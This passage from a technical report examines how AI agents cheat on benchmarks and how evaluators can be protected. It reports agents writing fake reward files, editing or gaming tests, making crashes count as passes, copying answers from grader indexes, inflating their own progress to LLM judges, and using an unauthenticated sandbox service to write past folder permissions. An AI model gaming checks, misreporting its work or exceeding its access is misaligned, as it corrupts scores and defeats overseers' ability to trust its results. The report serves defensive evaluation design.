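In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, but it clicked 31 March. The rewritten reasoning included claims that the agent had selected the 30th and that the site had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the original run as a failure and the rewritten one as a success, although the agent clicked the wrong date in both.

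The researchers measured the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge passes. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's rate by 27.3 points, from about 29% to 56%. Changes of style that added no new claims, such as a more confident tone, had smaller effects, typically 5 to 10 points. Models that were better at interpreting screenshots were less affected. All nine judges are at least a year old, so current models may be even less affected.

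A smaller experiment used live agents instead of edited transcripts. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks. The researchers told one to report problems plainly and the other to write confidently and play problems down. The agents had nearly the same true success rate, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements also helped somewhat. Removing the reasoning prevents it from misleading the judge, but o4-mini's recognition rate for genuine successes then fell by about 13 points, probably because the reasoning had helped it interpret the agent's actions. The researchers conclude that such defences mostly make a judge stricter,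 without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress.

A sounder defence is to check each claim against evidence that the solver did not write. The website's record of the booking would have settled the hot-spring case. The agents in this study could not alter the screenshots, but for coding tasks the harness itself has to produce the evidence.

The judge also needs access to the evidence it is grading. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial memo whose charts were lost when software extracted the text. The judge still gave credit for the chart items, while noting that it could not verify them. Once a vision model read the charts, the judge caught a bar in another memo that showed a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

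The same team, at the data company Scale AI, gave its judge three identical copies of one output and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Shi and colleagues therefore check items with code wherever code is reliable, and leave the rest to the judge.

### Judges that favour their own answers

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research from 2023 and 2024 reporting that models tend to favour their own outputs. The effect is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. Two studies from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

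*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, so the failures were known. A judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was its own. For example, if it wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures, it would pass more than 15% of its own. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models.

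*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a language model judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would write themselves. The bias was about as large for answers from the judge's whole model family, but that calculation includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show that the judge also favours other models in the family.

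In the earlier formula, self-preference raises *h* for only some solvers, so it can change their ranking. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of several judges reduces the bias but does not remove it.

A benchmark that ranks models from every major family has no neutral judge. Its operator could exclude judges from the same model family as the solver, but solvers from different families would then face different panels, some stricter than others. To correct for this, the operator could have every judge score the same set of answers whose quality people have already assessed.

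### Generators and evaluators in long-running systems

Developers also use a second model to improve an agent's work before it is finished. Anthropic described such a system in a 2026 engineering post on building complete applications. A *planner* expands a short request into a specification, and a *generator* writes the application. An *evaluator*, which this report calls a grader, then clicks through the running application as a user would and fails it if its score on any criterion falls below a threshold.

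The developer separated the roles because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In early runs, the separate evaluator was also lenient. It found real bugs, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. But making it sceptical proved much easier than making the generator self-critical. Over several rounds, the developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and revised its prompt.

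A single agent and the full system each built a program for making video games. Games made with the single agent's program did not respond to the controls, while those made with the full system's program were playable, but the full system cost more than 20 times as much. Because this was a single comparison and the full system also had a planner, it is unclear how much the evaluator contributed. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the developer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator already did reliably.

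An evaluator of this kind can't supply a benchmark score, because it sends its criticism back to the generator. In the first version of the system, the generator also worked with the evaluator to set the acceptance tests for each stage in advance. In a benchmark, the planner, generator and evaluator together count as the solver, so an independent grader has to judge their output.

A "separate reviewer" can mean several things, and each protects against something different.

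| What is separate | What this adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model looks for faults instead of continuing the work | It still has the solver's earlier reasoning in view, and the solver's access |
| Context, the text a model has in view | The reviewer starts afresh, and the harness chooses what it reads | The same model has the same blind spots and preferences |
| Model | Less self-preference and probably fewer shared mistakes | The solver's text can still mislead it |
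| Permissions | The solver cannot edit the reviewer's instructions, evidence or verdict | The reviewer can still judge wrongly |

Only separate permissions limit what the solver can change. An agent that can write to the success state keeps that access when the harness prompts it to act as a strict reviewer, so it can still record a pass. Separate agents can have this problem too. Anthropic's generator and evaluator communicate through files, and if both can write to the same folder, the generator could edit the evaluator's report. A reviewer with separate permissions would run in its own environment, read copies of the evidence that the solver can't change, and send its report directly to the harness.

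### A reviewer that advises people

A model reviewer can also flag suspicious runs for people to check, without changing the verdict. Hamin and Edelman published an example in December 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI had too many old transcripts for people to read, so it used models to search them for cheating. It counted a solution as cheating if it exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the task worked in practice, whether or not it broke a stated rule.

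CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using three models to look for cheating in transcripts. Each model read the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude. It rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the ratings and reported cases with an average of 5 or more. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

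| Benchmark | How models cheated | Logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.80% |

The rates are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. The models were also from 2025 or earlier. In CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, which helps explain the higher rate. In one run, GPT-4o kept sending random data to a server until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted the crash as a successful exploit.

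Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones, according to CAISI. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores them. A reviewer that reports every attempt will therefore report many runs whose scores are valid.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. Those solutions must stay hidden from the solver, so reviewers that have them need to be isolated from it like any other verifier.

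### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript shows what the agent tried, but it often doesn't show whether the attempt affected the score. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, transcript and original result for 40 runs and asked whether each run involved reward hacking. The model was right 36.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others.

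The BenchShield tool also uses records from the evaluation's infrastructure, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. In a test on 144 runs, it gave no verdict on 18 and was right about 121 of the other 126, or 96%. Counting the 18 undecided runs as errors would lower its accuracy to 84%.

The gap between 36% and 96% overstates the value of infrastructure records, because the two tests used different runs. In 34 of the 144 runs, the harness ran the task's official solution, which is probably easier to classify than an agent's own work. The 36% is also suspiciously low, since reversing every answer would have scored nearly 64%. The model may therefore have used a different definition of reward hacking from the human annotators. CAISI's reviewers had the intended solutions and examples of what to count, so the 36% is weak evidence of their accuracy.

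Cheating can also be absent from infrastructure records but visible to a language model that reads the work. In one task, an agent had to write a program that generates movements for a two-legged robot. The program also changed the grader's model of the robot, making the limbs almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The records of the agent's actions showed only that it had edited its own file. A language model that read the program and its earlier versions found the tampering, including a revision that helped the program locate the robot model during grading.

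BenchShield lets such a finding qualify a run but not change the recorded events. It reports its verdict on cheating separately from the task's result. It costs $5 to $10 per run with all the model auditors.

### Why a flag should not change the verdict by itself

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, CAISI's rate for Cybench, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but flags 2% of the honest runs. It flags 27 cheated runs and about 199 honest ones. About 12% of its flags are correct, so a harness that automatically failed every flagged run would fail mostly honest ones.

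People can resolve these cases by checking the 226 flagged runs, which would take about 57 hours at 15 minutes each. Reading all 10,000 runs would take 2,500 hours.

Automatic failure is easier to defend when cheating is common. If 3,000 of the 10,000 runs involved cheating, the same reviewer would flag 2,840 runs, and 95% of the flags would be correct. Checking them all would take 710 hours. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs by hand when violations are rare, and considering a model judge that fails them automatically when violations are frequent. A strict penalty doesn't have to be automatic, though. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* sets the reward to zero for any run with reward hacking and requires a transcript for every pass, so people can check the evidence before applying the penalty.

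Automatically failing every pass that the reviewer flags can distort the ranking even when most flags are correct, because the reviewer may make more mistakes about some models than others. A safer rule is to hold a flagged pass until a person decides, and never to let the reviewer grant a pass that the verifier refused. A solver that misled the reviewer would then avoid an extra check but could not turn a failure into a pass.

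People should also read a random sample of the runs that were not flagged. In the first example, the reviewer missed only 3 cheated runs among 9,774, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none of them. If it had missed 1,000, the same sample would contain about ten.

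## Who may record that a task succeeded

A benchmark can report the wrong result even when the verifier's verdict is correct, because the harness reads the result from a stored record called the success state. Anything that can write to that record can mark the task as passed.

FrontierSWE is a benchmark of 17 difficult programming tasks. Its grader writes the reward to a file, which Harbor then reads. Wang and colleagues found that the solver, which works earlier in the same sandbox, can write to that file's folder and leave a passing reward there in advance. If the test script stops early, for example because a file is missing, nothing replaces the solver's reward and Harbor records a pass.

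### Where benchmarks keep the record

| Form of the record | Example | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward file | FrontierSWE | The grader, and the solver before grading starts |
| Exit code | A grader that accepts the submitted program's own exit code | The solver's code, which can exit with any code |
| Log line | SWE-bench's test log | The test program, and any code in the patch |
| Result in the grader's memory | AgentBench's database tasks | The grader, and the solver, because the grader may run its answer as code |
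| Database row | An order in a simulated online shop | The shop's software, when the solver uses the site |
| Ticket or feature status | A to-do list that an agent maintains | Usually the agent that did the work |

In AgentBench's database tasks, a submitted answer can replace the function that compares answers, so that every later answer passes. The annotators for BenchShield (Zheng et al.) repeatedly found a related problem, in which the grader loads a submitted file in a format that can run code during loading. In both cases, the solver has no write permission of its own but can use the grader's.

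The remedy for the first four forms is to remove the solver's access. SplitBench does this by deciding the verdict outside the environment that runs the candidate. Database rows and ticket statuses are harder to protect because the solver may have to change them to do its work.

### From submission to verdict

A benchmark can make the write permission explicit by giving each attempt a status and allowing only one role to make each change.

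| Change of status | Only role allowed to make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt → submitted | Harness | The solver has stopped and the harness has stored the candidate |
| Submitted → evaluated | Harness | The test run has ended, whether in an observation, a crash or a timeout |
| Evaluated → passed | Verifier | The observation meets every acceptance condition |
| Evaluated → failed | Verifier | The observation is wrong, malformed or missing |
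| Submitted or evaluated → invalid | Harness | A fault outside the candidate's environment prevented a verdict |

The evaluator, which the candidate's code could take over, can't change the status. The harness sets the status to "submitted", "evaluated" or "invalid", none of which earns credit.

"Passed", "failed" and "invalid" are final. After an infrastructure fault, the harness can grade the stored candidate again under a new record. If a person later finds that a pass involved cheating, the correction should be a separate entry, so that outsiders can see both the verdict and the reason for overruling it. BenchShield's verdict on cheating, which is also separate from the task's result, is one of four labels:

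- **Checked:** the run met all the checks that applied to it.
- **Vector exposed:** the task has a weakness, but nothing shows that the agent used it.
- **Agent violation:** the agent used or attempted a forbidden route.
- **Inconclusive:** the evidence is missing or contradictory.

An "invalid" status can also inflate a score if the solver can trigger it. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 tasks and can make the infrastructure fail on 40 of the other 70. If the benchmark leaves invalid attempts out of the total, the agent's score rises from 30% to 50% (30 of 60). In their checklist for benchmark developers, Wang and colleagues therefore warn against silently excluding crashed tasks. Developers should publish the number of invalid attempts for each agent, and a person should investigate if one agent has far more than the others.

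### The stages before a false pass

The harness reads the success state at the end of a run, but a false pass often begins much earlier. BenchShield follows a run through six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff, grading, collection of the reward, and the release of results such as logs and feedback. Zheng and colleagues define seven "integrity dimensions", which are conditions that a run must meet during these stages.

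| Dimension | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Observation integrity | The solver never sees protected material | It reads the hidden labels |
| Authority integrity | The solver can't control anything that belongs to the grader | It replaces the test program |
| Handoff integrity | The solver's work reaches grading only as declared files | An undeclared settings file enters the tests |
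| Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the grader's own output | The harness reads a reward file that the solver wrote |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result never becomes a pass | The harness counts a crashed test as passed |
| Release and reset integrity | Logs, feedback and leftovers don't give a solver forbidden help | A run starts with the previous run's files |
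| Semantic adequacy | The accepted evidence shows that the solver did the intended task | The solver submits copied labels as its own analysis |

Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six conditions as rules in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A checking program then explored the possible sequences of steps. In a safe configuration, no sequence should break a rule, and at least one honest run must be able to finish, since a system that blocked every run would also break no rules. When the researchers switch off a protection, the checker should find a sequence that breaks a rule. These checks apply only to the model, so BenchShield tries to establish from records of the run whether a real container behaves like the model. The seventh condition depends on what the task means, so BenchShield leaves it for review.

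To study how agents cheat, researchers assembled 456 runs from three benchmarks, drawing on more than 31,000 public runs. Three annotators independently reviewed each of the 456. The researchers found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69%.

The 69% comes from a sample of 456 runs. The researchers selected runs with complete records and deliberately included elicited exploits, in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat, alongside spontaneous ones. Of these runs, 383 came from Terminal-Bench 3 and only 55 from SkillsBench, out of its 23,648. A sample chosen this way can't show how often agents cheat, though Zheng and colleagues cite the 69% as confirming the scale of the problem.

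The corpus is more useful for showing the order in which cheating happens. The annotators divided the 314 runs into 419 exploit episodes and recorded the sequence of conditions that each one broke. Violations of observation integrity came first in 69 sequences and last in 4, while violations of reward provenance and failure handling together came first in 5 and last in 77. The most common sequence, which occurred 24 times, began with control of something that belonged to the grader and ended with a score from an untrusted source. In another 21 cases, the same kind of control led to a failure that counted as a pass.

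FrontierSWE's reward file fits this pattern, since anyone who can write to its folder can control the score. Protecting the record can therefore stop some attacks after an earlier protection has failed. But it would not stop most of the cheating in this corpus, because only 110 of the 419 episodes had separate first and last steps, and a solver that submits a copied answer doesn't need to change the record.

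Agents also tended to cheat late. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run and the median first successful attempt at 76%, after the agent had done legitimate work. Inspecting the environment before the run can reveal a weakness but not whether the agent will use it.

### When a crash counts as a pass

A grader fails open if it treats a crash, a timeout or a malformed result as a pass, and fails closed if it treats them as not passed. Failing open is rarely deliberate and usually happens because the grader checks for signs of failure and counts the task as passed when it finds none.

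MLE-Bench uses machine-learning contests as tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, its grader catches any error during scoring and returns an empty score, which later code does not treat as a failure. If a submission has the right columns but contains values that the scoring formula can't process, the formula crashes and the attempt is not marked as failed.

A solver can benefit from a grading fault without cheating. When Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with the original graders, they found five cases in which the original grader counted crashed tests as passed, all on one DeepSWE task. Each model had made four attempts at the task. All four of GPT 6.1 Sol's attempts received a false pass, as did one of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. In the earlier formula, a fault like this gives two honest agents different values of *h*.

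SplitBench fails a case if the adapter crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns a malformed observation, just as it does for a wrong answer. The candidate controls everything in the adapter's environment, so it could have caused the error. Only an infrastructure error, such as a failure of the software that runs the containers, makes the attempt invalid. An invalid attempt has no verdict and never counts as a pass.

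This rule will sometimes be unfair. An honest candidate may run out of time because the machine is overloaded, and from inside the test environment this looks the same as a slow program. The harness can look for evidence that the candidate could not have produced, such as the host machine's load records, and grade the candidate again if it finds a fault. It shouldn't rerun every failure, because the extra tries would inflate the score.

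A grader can also award passes by default when a check is missing. FieldWorkArena tests agents on work in factories and shops, such as spotting safety hazards. An audit by Wang and other Berkeley researchers found that the benchmark's validator checked only that the last message came from the assistant, not whether the answer was correct (AI Beat, 2026). *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked* (learnagentic) reports that an empty response was enough to pass all 890 tasks. Restricting who can record a success would not have prevented these false passes, because the benchmark's own grader recorded them.

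Wang and colleagues' checklist includes two easy tests for this kind of fault. Developers should confirm that the grader calls its checking functions, which may exist in the code without running. They should also run an agent that gives only empty responses and investigate any task on which it scores above zero.

### Agents that mark their own work as done

Agents that work on long projects often keep a list of what they have finished. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a system that uses such a list to build software over many sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last. The first agent turns the request into a list of features, often more than 200, each with a "passes" field set to false. In later sessions, a coding agent works on the features and changes a feature's field to true when it considers that feature finished.

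According to JR Academy, a training provider, the coding agent is instructed to change only this field and not to edit or remove the tests on the list. The agent can still write to the whole file, however. Anthropic stored the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite that format than ordinary text, but according to AI Engineer, the format does not prevent harmful edits. Even an agent that follows the instructions controls the field that determines whether a feature counts as complete.

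According to ericfode's summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents marked features as finished too soon. They often tested separate pieces of code and missed failures in the interface. A later session that uses the feature list to choose its next job will skip any feature wrongly marked as passing, whereas wrongly marking a finished feature as failing only causes some repeated work. A feature should therefore be marked "not passed" when there is doubt.

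The list was used to pass information between sessions, not as a benchmark score, so some errors were tolerable. Errors matter more if a company uses the same field to decide what to release, or a developer uses it as a training reward. In those cases, the agent should only be able to mark a feature as ready for testing, which corresponds to "submitted", and a separate verifier should decide whether it passes. Anthropic's 2026 system moved toward this by using a separate evaluator, which also inspected the application's database and checked 27 criteria for the game maker's level editor.

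The record of a pass should also include the version of the software that the evaluator tested, because an agent may break a finished feature while working on the next, leaving an outdated "true" in the list. If the harness works out each feature's status from the verifier's latest verdict on the current version, the agent has no status field to edit, and each feature must be tested again after any change to the code.

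### When changing the checked state is the task

Suppose the solver has to cancel order 1042 in a simulated online shop, and the verifier checks that order's row in the shop's database. WebArena grades many of its tasks by outcome like this. The solver has to change the row to complete the task, so the benchmark has to control how it does so. The solver should use the shop's web pages with the access of an ordinary customer or employee, and have no direct connection to the database.

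Even a browser may have more access than the task needs. AI Beat reports that WebArena's browser could open files on the local disk, including the task configuration that held the expected answers. In ClawsBench, where agents work in a simulated office, almost all the exploits Zheng and colleagues recorded involved reading protected information in the simulated services.

If the task is to cancel an order, the verifier should look up the order itself, through a read-only account that the solver can't use, after the harness has stopped the solver. The solver's report that it cancelled the order is not enough, and neither is a confirmation page in its browser, since the page could appear without the database having changed. For a desktop task, the harness can shut down the solver's machine and use another computer to read the finished document from its disk, so that any programs the solver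 altered can't affect the reading. If a task depends on a program that is still running, the verifier has to query that program from outside before the shutdown.

The verifier also needs to check the order before the agent starts. If the shop wasn't properly reset after an earlier run, order 1042 may already be cancelled, and an agent that does nothing will pass. Doing nothing can also produce the right final state when the agent is supposed to refuse a request. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. For a refusal task, the verifier therefore has to check both the database and what the agent told the customer.

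The database shows that someone cancelled the order but may not show how. A log kept by the web server, or by a relay between the agent and the site, can reveal that the agent used an administrator's page or another customer's account. The solver must not be able to write to this log.

A case from SkillsBench shows why checking the final state isn't enough. The agent had to plan city districts for the strategy game *Civilization VI* and save its answer in a folder that only the root account could change. Zheng and colleagues report that the agent found the sandbox's management service, which accepted commands without a password, and used it to put the file there. Anyone who checked the file's owner would have seen an authorised account. The agent seems to have been working around a badly configured folder, and the grader rejected the file. But the agent could have used the same service to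 write to other protected folders, and because the service belonged to the sandbox, reviewing the task's own files would not have revealed it.

Logs can also be incomplete. BenchShield reconstructs what an agent did inside its container from the agent's tool calls, so it can miss network connections that a program opens directly. When BenchShield can't interpret a command, it does not certify the run.

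**Unwanted side effects.** An agent that cancels every order in the shop has also cancelled order 1042. To catch this, the verifier can compare the database before and after the run. Let *D* be the set of changes it finds, *R* the changes that the task requires and *A* the harmless changes that may accompany them. The agent passes if

*R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *R* ∪ *A*.

Every required change must have happened, and any other change must be one the benchmark's author allowed. Here *R* contains the cancellation of order 1042, while *A* might contain a new login time and the return of the goods to stock. If the agent also cancelled order 1043, *D* would contain a change that is in neither set, so the agent would fail.

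Choosing *R* and *A* is the difficult part. Shi and colleagues describe a task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, in which the agent has to schedule a meeting. A small difference in timing or formatting can give a successful agent a score of zero. But if *A* is too broad, real damage goes unnoticed. The task's author can run several correct solutions that take different routes and see which extra changes they make.

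A comparison of the two database states also misses anything the agent changed and then restored. The agent could give itself administrator rights, use them to cancel the order and then remove them. The final database would look correct, and only the log would show that the agent had used those rights.

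## How much cheating each separation prevents, and what it costs

Removing a permission takes work, so benchmark developers need to know which removals prevent the most cheating. The attacks described so far show what agents did with the permissions they had. A few studies have removed permissions, one or a few at a time, and measured how much cheating remained.

### Locking the evaluator and withholding test data

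*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agent edits the training code, and a script in the same workspace then measures the trained model on test data. An agent can inflate its score by changing that script or by training on the test data. The researchers blocked each method separately and then both together, and ran a scripted attacker that always tried both methods.

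| Condition | Tampering with the score succeeds | Training on test data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

With the evaluator locked, the agent can still edit its copy of the script, but the harness computes the score with an untouched copy outside the workspace.

Every rate is 0% or 100% because the attacker follows a fixed script. The table shows that each lock stops the scripted cheating it is meant to stop, and that neither stops the other kind, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheat. The denial of test data may also be less effective than the table suggests. It works inside the running program, and Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that their file log can miss reads by child processes. A more sophisticated attacker might be able to read the test data that way.

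The researchers also ran two ordinary agents and asked them only to improve the metric. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data. Tampering succeeded in half of the runs when the evaluator was unlocked and in none when it was locked.

The figure of one half is probably a poor guide to how often agents tamper. It pools two agents, each run 120 times per condition with each language model. If one agent always tampered and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 0.5, as the paper reports for both models. If every run had an independent 50% chance of tampering, exactly 120 of 240 runs would involve tampering only about 5% of the time, and this would happen for both models less than 0.3% of the time. The paper gives no separate rates for the two agents, and 0.5 could be rounded, so this split between them is an inference.

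The models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), were also very weak by current standards, and both date from 2024 or earlier. Better agents might have targeted the test data too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Planted shortcuts are easier to find than accidental ones, so 57.1% isn't an estimate for ordinary benchmarks, but it shows that tampering isn't limited to small models.

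### Hidden, read-only and writable tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied what agents could do with the tests. They made the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified contradict the instruction, either by changing one expected value or by adding a test that conflicts with an existing one. This gave 349 tasks of each kind. They told the agents to follow the instruction and leave the tests alone, so any pass means the agent broke the instruction.

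With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed value. On the tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%.

When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to near zero. Most of the few remaining passes were not really cheating, because the solutions were written broadly enough to satisfy an unexpected test. But the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

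Read-only tests restored that honest performance. The agent could read the tests, and the harness reversed any edits before scoring. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests. It left three other methods open:

- making an object that equals everything it is compared with;
- recognising a particular test and returning the answer it expects;
- counting calls to a function, so that the same input gives different answers each time.

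On the conflicting tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheated passes. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of theirs, so the three methods that still work when the tests are read-only made up at least 42%. Making the tests read-only would therefore remove a larger share of the Claude models' cheated passes than of GPT-5's, which could distort a ranking between them.

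Hiding the tests lowers agents' honest performance, but the drop is hard to interpret because visible tests both help an agent find real mistakes and reveal details that the instruction leaves out. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so the lower score is closer to the one developers usually report.

Giving agents feedback from the grader involves a similar trade-off. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. Averaged over the models, this raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

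Two easier measures left the agent's access unchanged. A stricter prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on simpler coding tasks, but lowered it only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tests. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person worked much better for OpenAI's models. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with slightly worse performance on the original tasks. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

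These rates are high partly because the agents had no honest way to pass. In a benchmark that could be passed honestly, o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs.

### Hardening tasks that agents can solve honestly

That benchmark is from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). Its tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The baseline environment imitates common practice by keeping grading scripts and related data close to the agent's files. Among 13 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

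In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for records that match certain conditions. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found the grader's index and copied the answers from it in two calls. With the index removed, o3 solved the task honestly.

Thaman tested four protective measures, first separately and then together.

| Measure | Runs with cheating | Reduction |
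|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random file names or markers that must carry through each step | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the agent really performed each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| No access to grading data and other unneeded files | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protected grading files, an outside grader and rejection of malformed output | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

No single measure removed half of the cheating. The four reductions add up to about 131%, so some measures must have stopped the same exploits. If the measures had worked independently, cheating would have remained in 6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58, or about 1.3%, of runs. The observed 0.8% is lower, which suggests that the measures mostly covered different exploits. A developer therefore gains more from combining them than their separate results would suggest.

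The agents' success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures include runs that cheated and still produced a correct answer, as o3 did with the index. If all the cheated runs were counted as successes, the clean success rate was 76.7% before hardening and 82.0% after. If none of them were, it was 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Across the possible combinations of these figures, hardening lowered the clean success rate by at most about 1.2 points and may have raised it by as many as 6. A gain would be consistent with Dreadnode's finding that models told not to cheat solved more tasks cleanly.

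The 6.5% baseline is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' main rates, possibly because it includes longer or harder tasks. Cheating did increase with difficulty. On harder versions of the tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, though the second increase is small enough that it could be chance. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 0.8% may already be too low for current agents.

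### Six mechanisms applied to past runs

Zheng and colleagues compared more mechanisms, on real benchmarks, using their collection of exploits, which covers 178 task packages (each a task's files and settings) and 419 episodes of reward hacking. For each episode, they asked whether a given mechanism would have made the agent's exploit impossible. They then repeated the analysis with a formal model of an evaluation and got broadly the same results about what each mechanism can protect.

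The results refer to the conditions that BenchShield checks. A package is "exposed" on a condition if at least one episode broke that condition, and a mechanism "removes" the exposure only if it would have stopped every such episode.

| Mechanism, used alone | Exposed packages removed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% on each of four conditions: observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
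| Grader's files hidden until grading | Most of the same effect on observation |
| Agent runs without administrator rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Task files made read-only | About a third on authority |
| Restricted system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Network blocked | 2% |

The second row is useful to developers who can't provide a separate environment. Most leaked answers were in ordinary files that the grader did not need until the agent had finished, so adding them only then would have kept them secret. But the tests would still run in a container that the agent may have altered.

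Making files read-only prevented less cheating because agents instead changed installed packages, wrote through a service that was already running, or put the exploit in the work they were supposed to submit.

None of the six mechanisms helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy, which depend on how the grader interprets a result, not on who can access it.

### What a review of past runs can't show

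Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the mechanisms in place. They assumed that an agent would not have cheated if its method had been blocked, but it might have tried another method.

Zeng and colleagues moved graders into separate sandboxes and attacked them again. Based on the success rates reported earlier, the separate sandbox cut Claude Opus 5's successful attacks by 81% when the attacker had published exploits to work from, by 57% when it knew only the task, and by 3% when it had read the grading code. The first figure is close to Zheng and colleagues' 82–95%, which makes sense because both measure protection against exploits that were already known. The 3% is a better guide to what a determined attacker could still do. However, some of the attacks exploited weak tests rather than the boundary, so even that figure doesn't mean the boundary itself was useless.

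Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 146 of the 178 packages, and a benchmark with different weaknesses would give different percentages.

### Why blocking the network removed only 2%

The network result seems to contradict Cursor's audit, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 copied a published fix from the web in 57% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro. In Dreadnode's study, too, web searches far outnumbered attempts to probe the sandbox when the prompt didn't mention cheating.

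The difference lies mainly in where the answers were. The answers to SWE-bench Pro and Cybench were already on the web. The Terminal-Bench 3 runs came from its maintainers' public checks of new tasks, so the web probably held few solutions. Zheng and colleagues describe the exploits in their collection as mostly local, meaning that the agent used something already inside its environment. Exceptions, such as the agent that downloaded the telecom labels, were too rare to affect many packages.

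A developer can therefore estimate the value of a network block by searching online for the benchmark's answers. If they are easy to find, the block may matter more than any other measure. Cursor's score comparison can't show how much more, because Cursor sealed the repository history at the same time.

The agent also must not be able to bypass the block. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, notes that an agent can see and remove the settings that direct its traffic through a proxy. The system therefore blocks direct connections at the network level, except to a package service and the training program. When a sandbox starts, it tries to reach three addresses that should be blocked, and the run fails immediately if it reaches any of them. This check adds little overhead and catches a misconfigured block before it can affect a score.

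### When an outside check makes cheating worse

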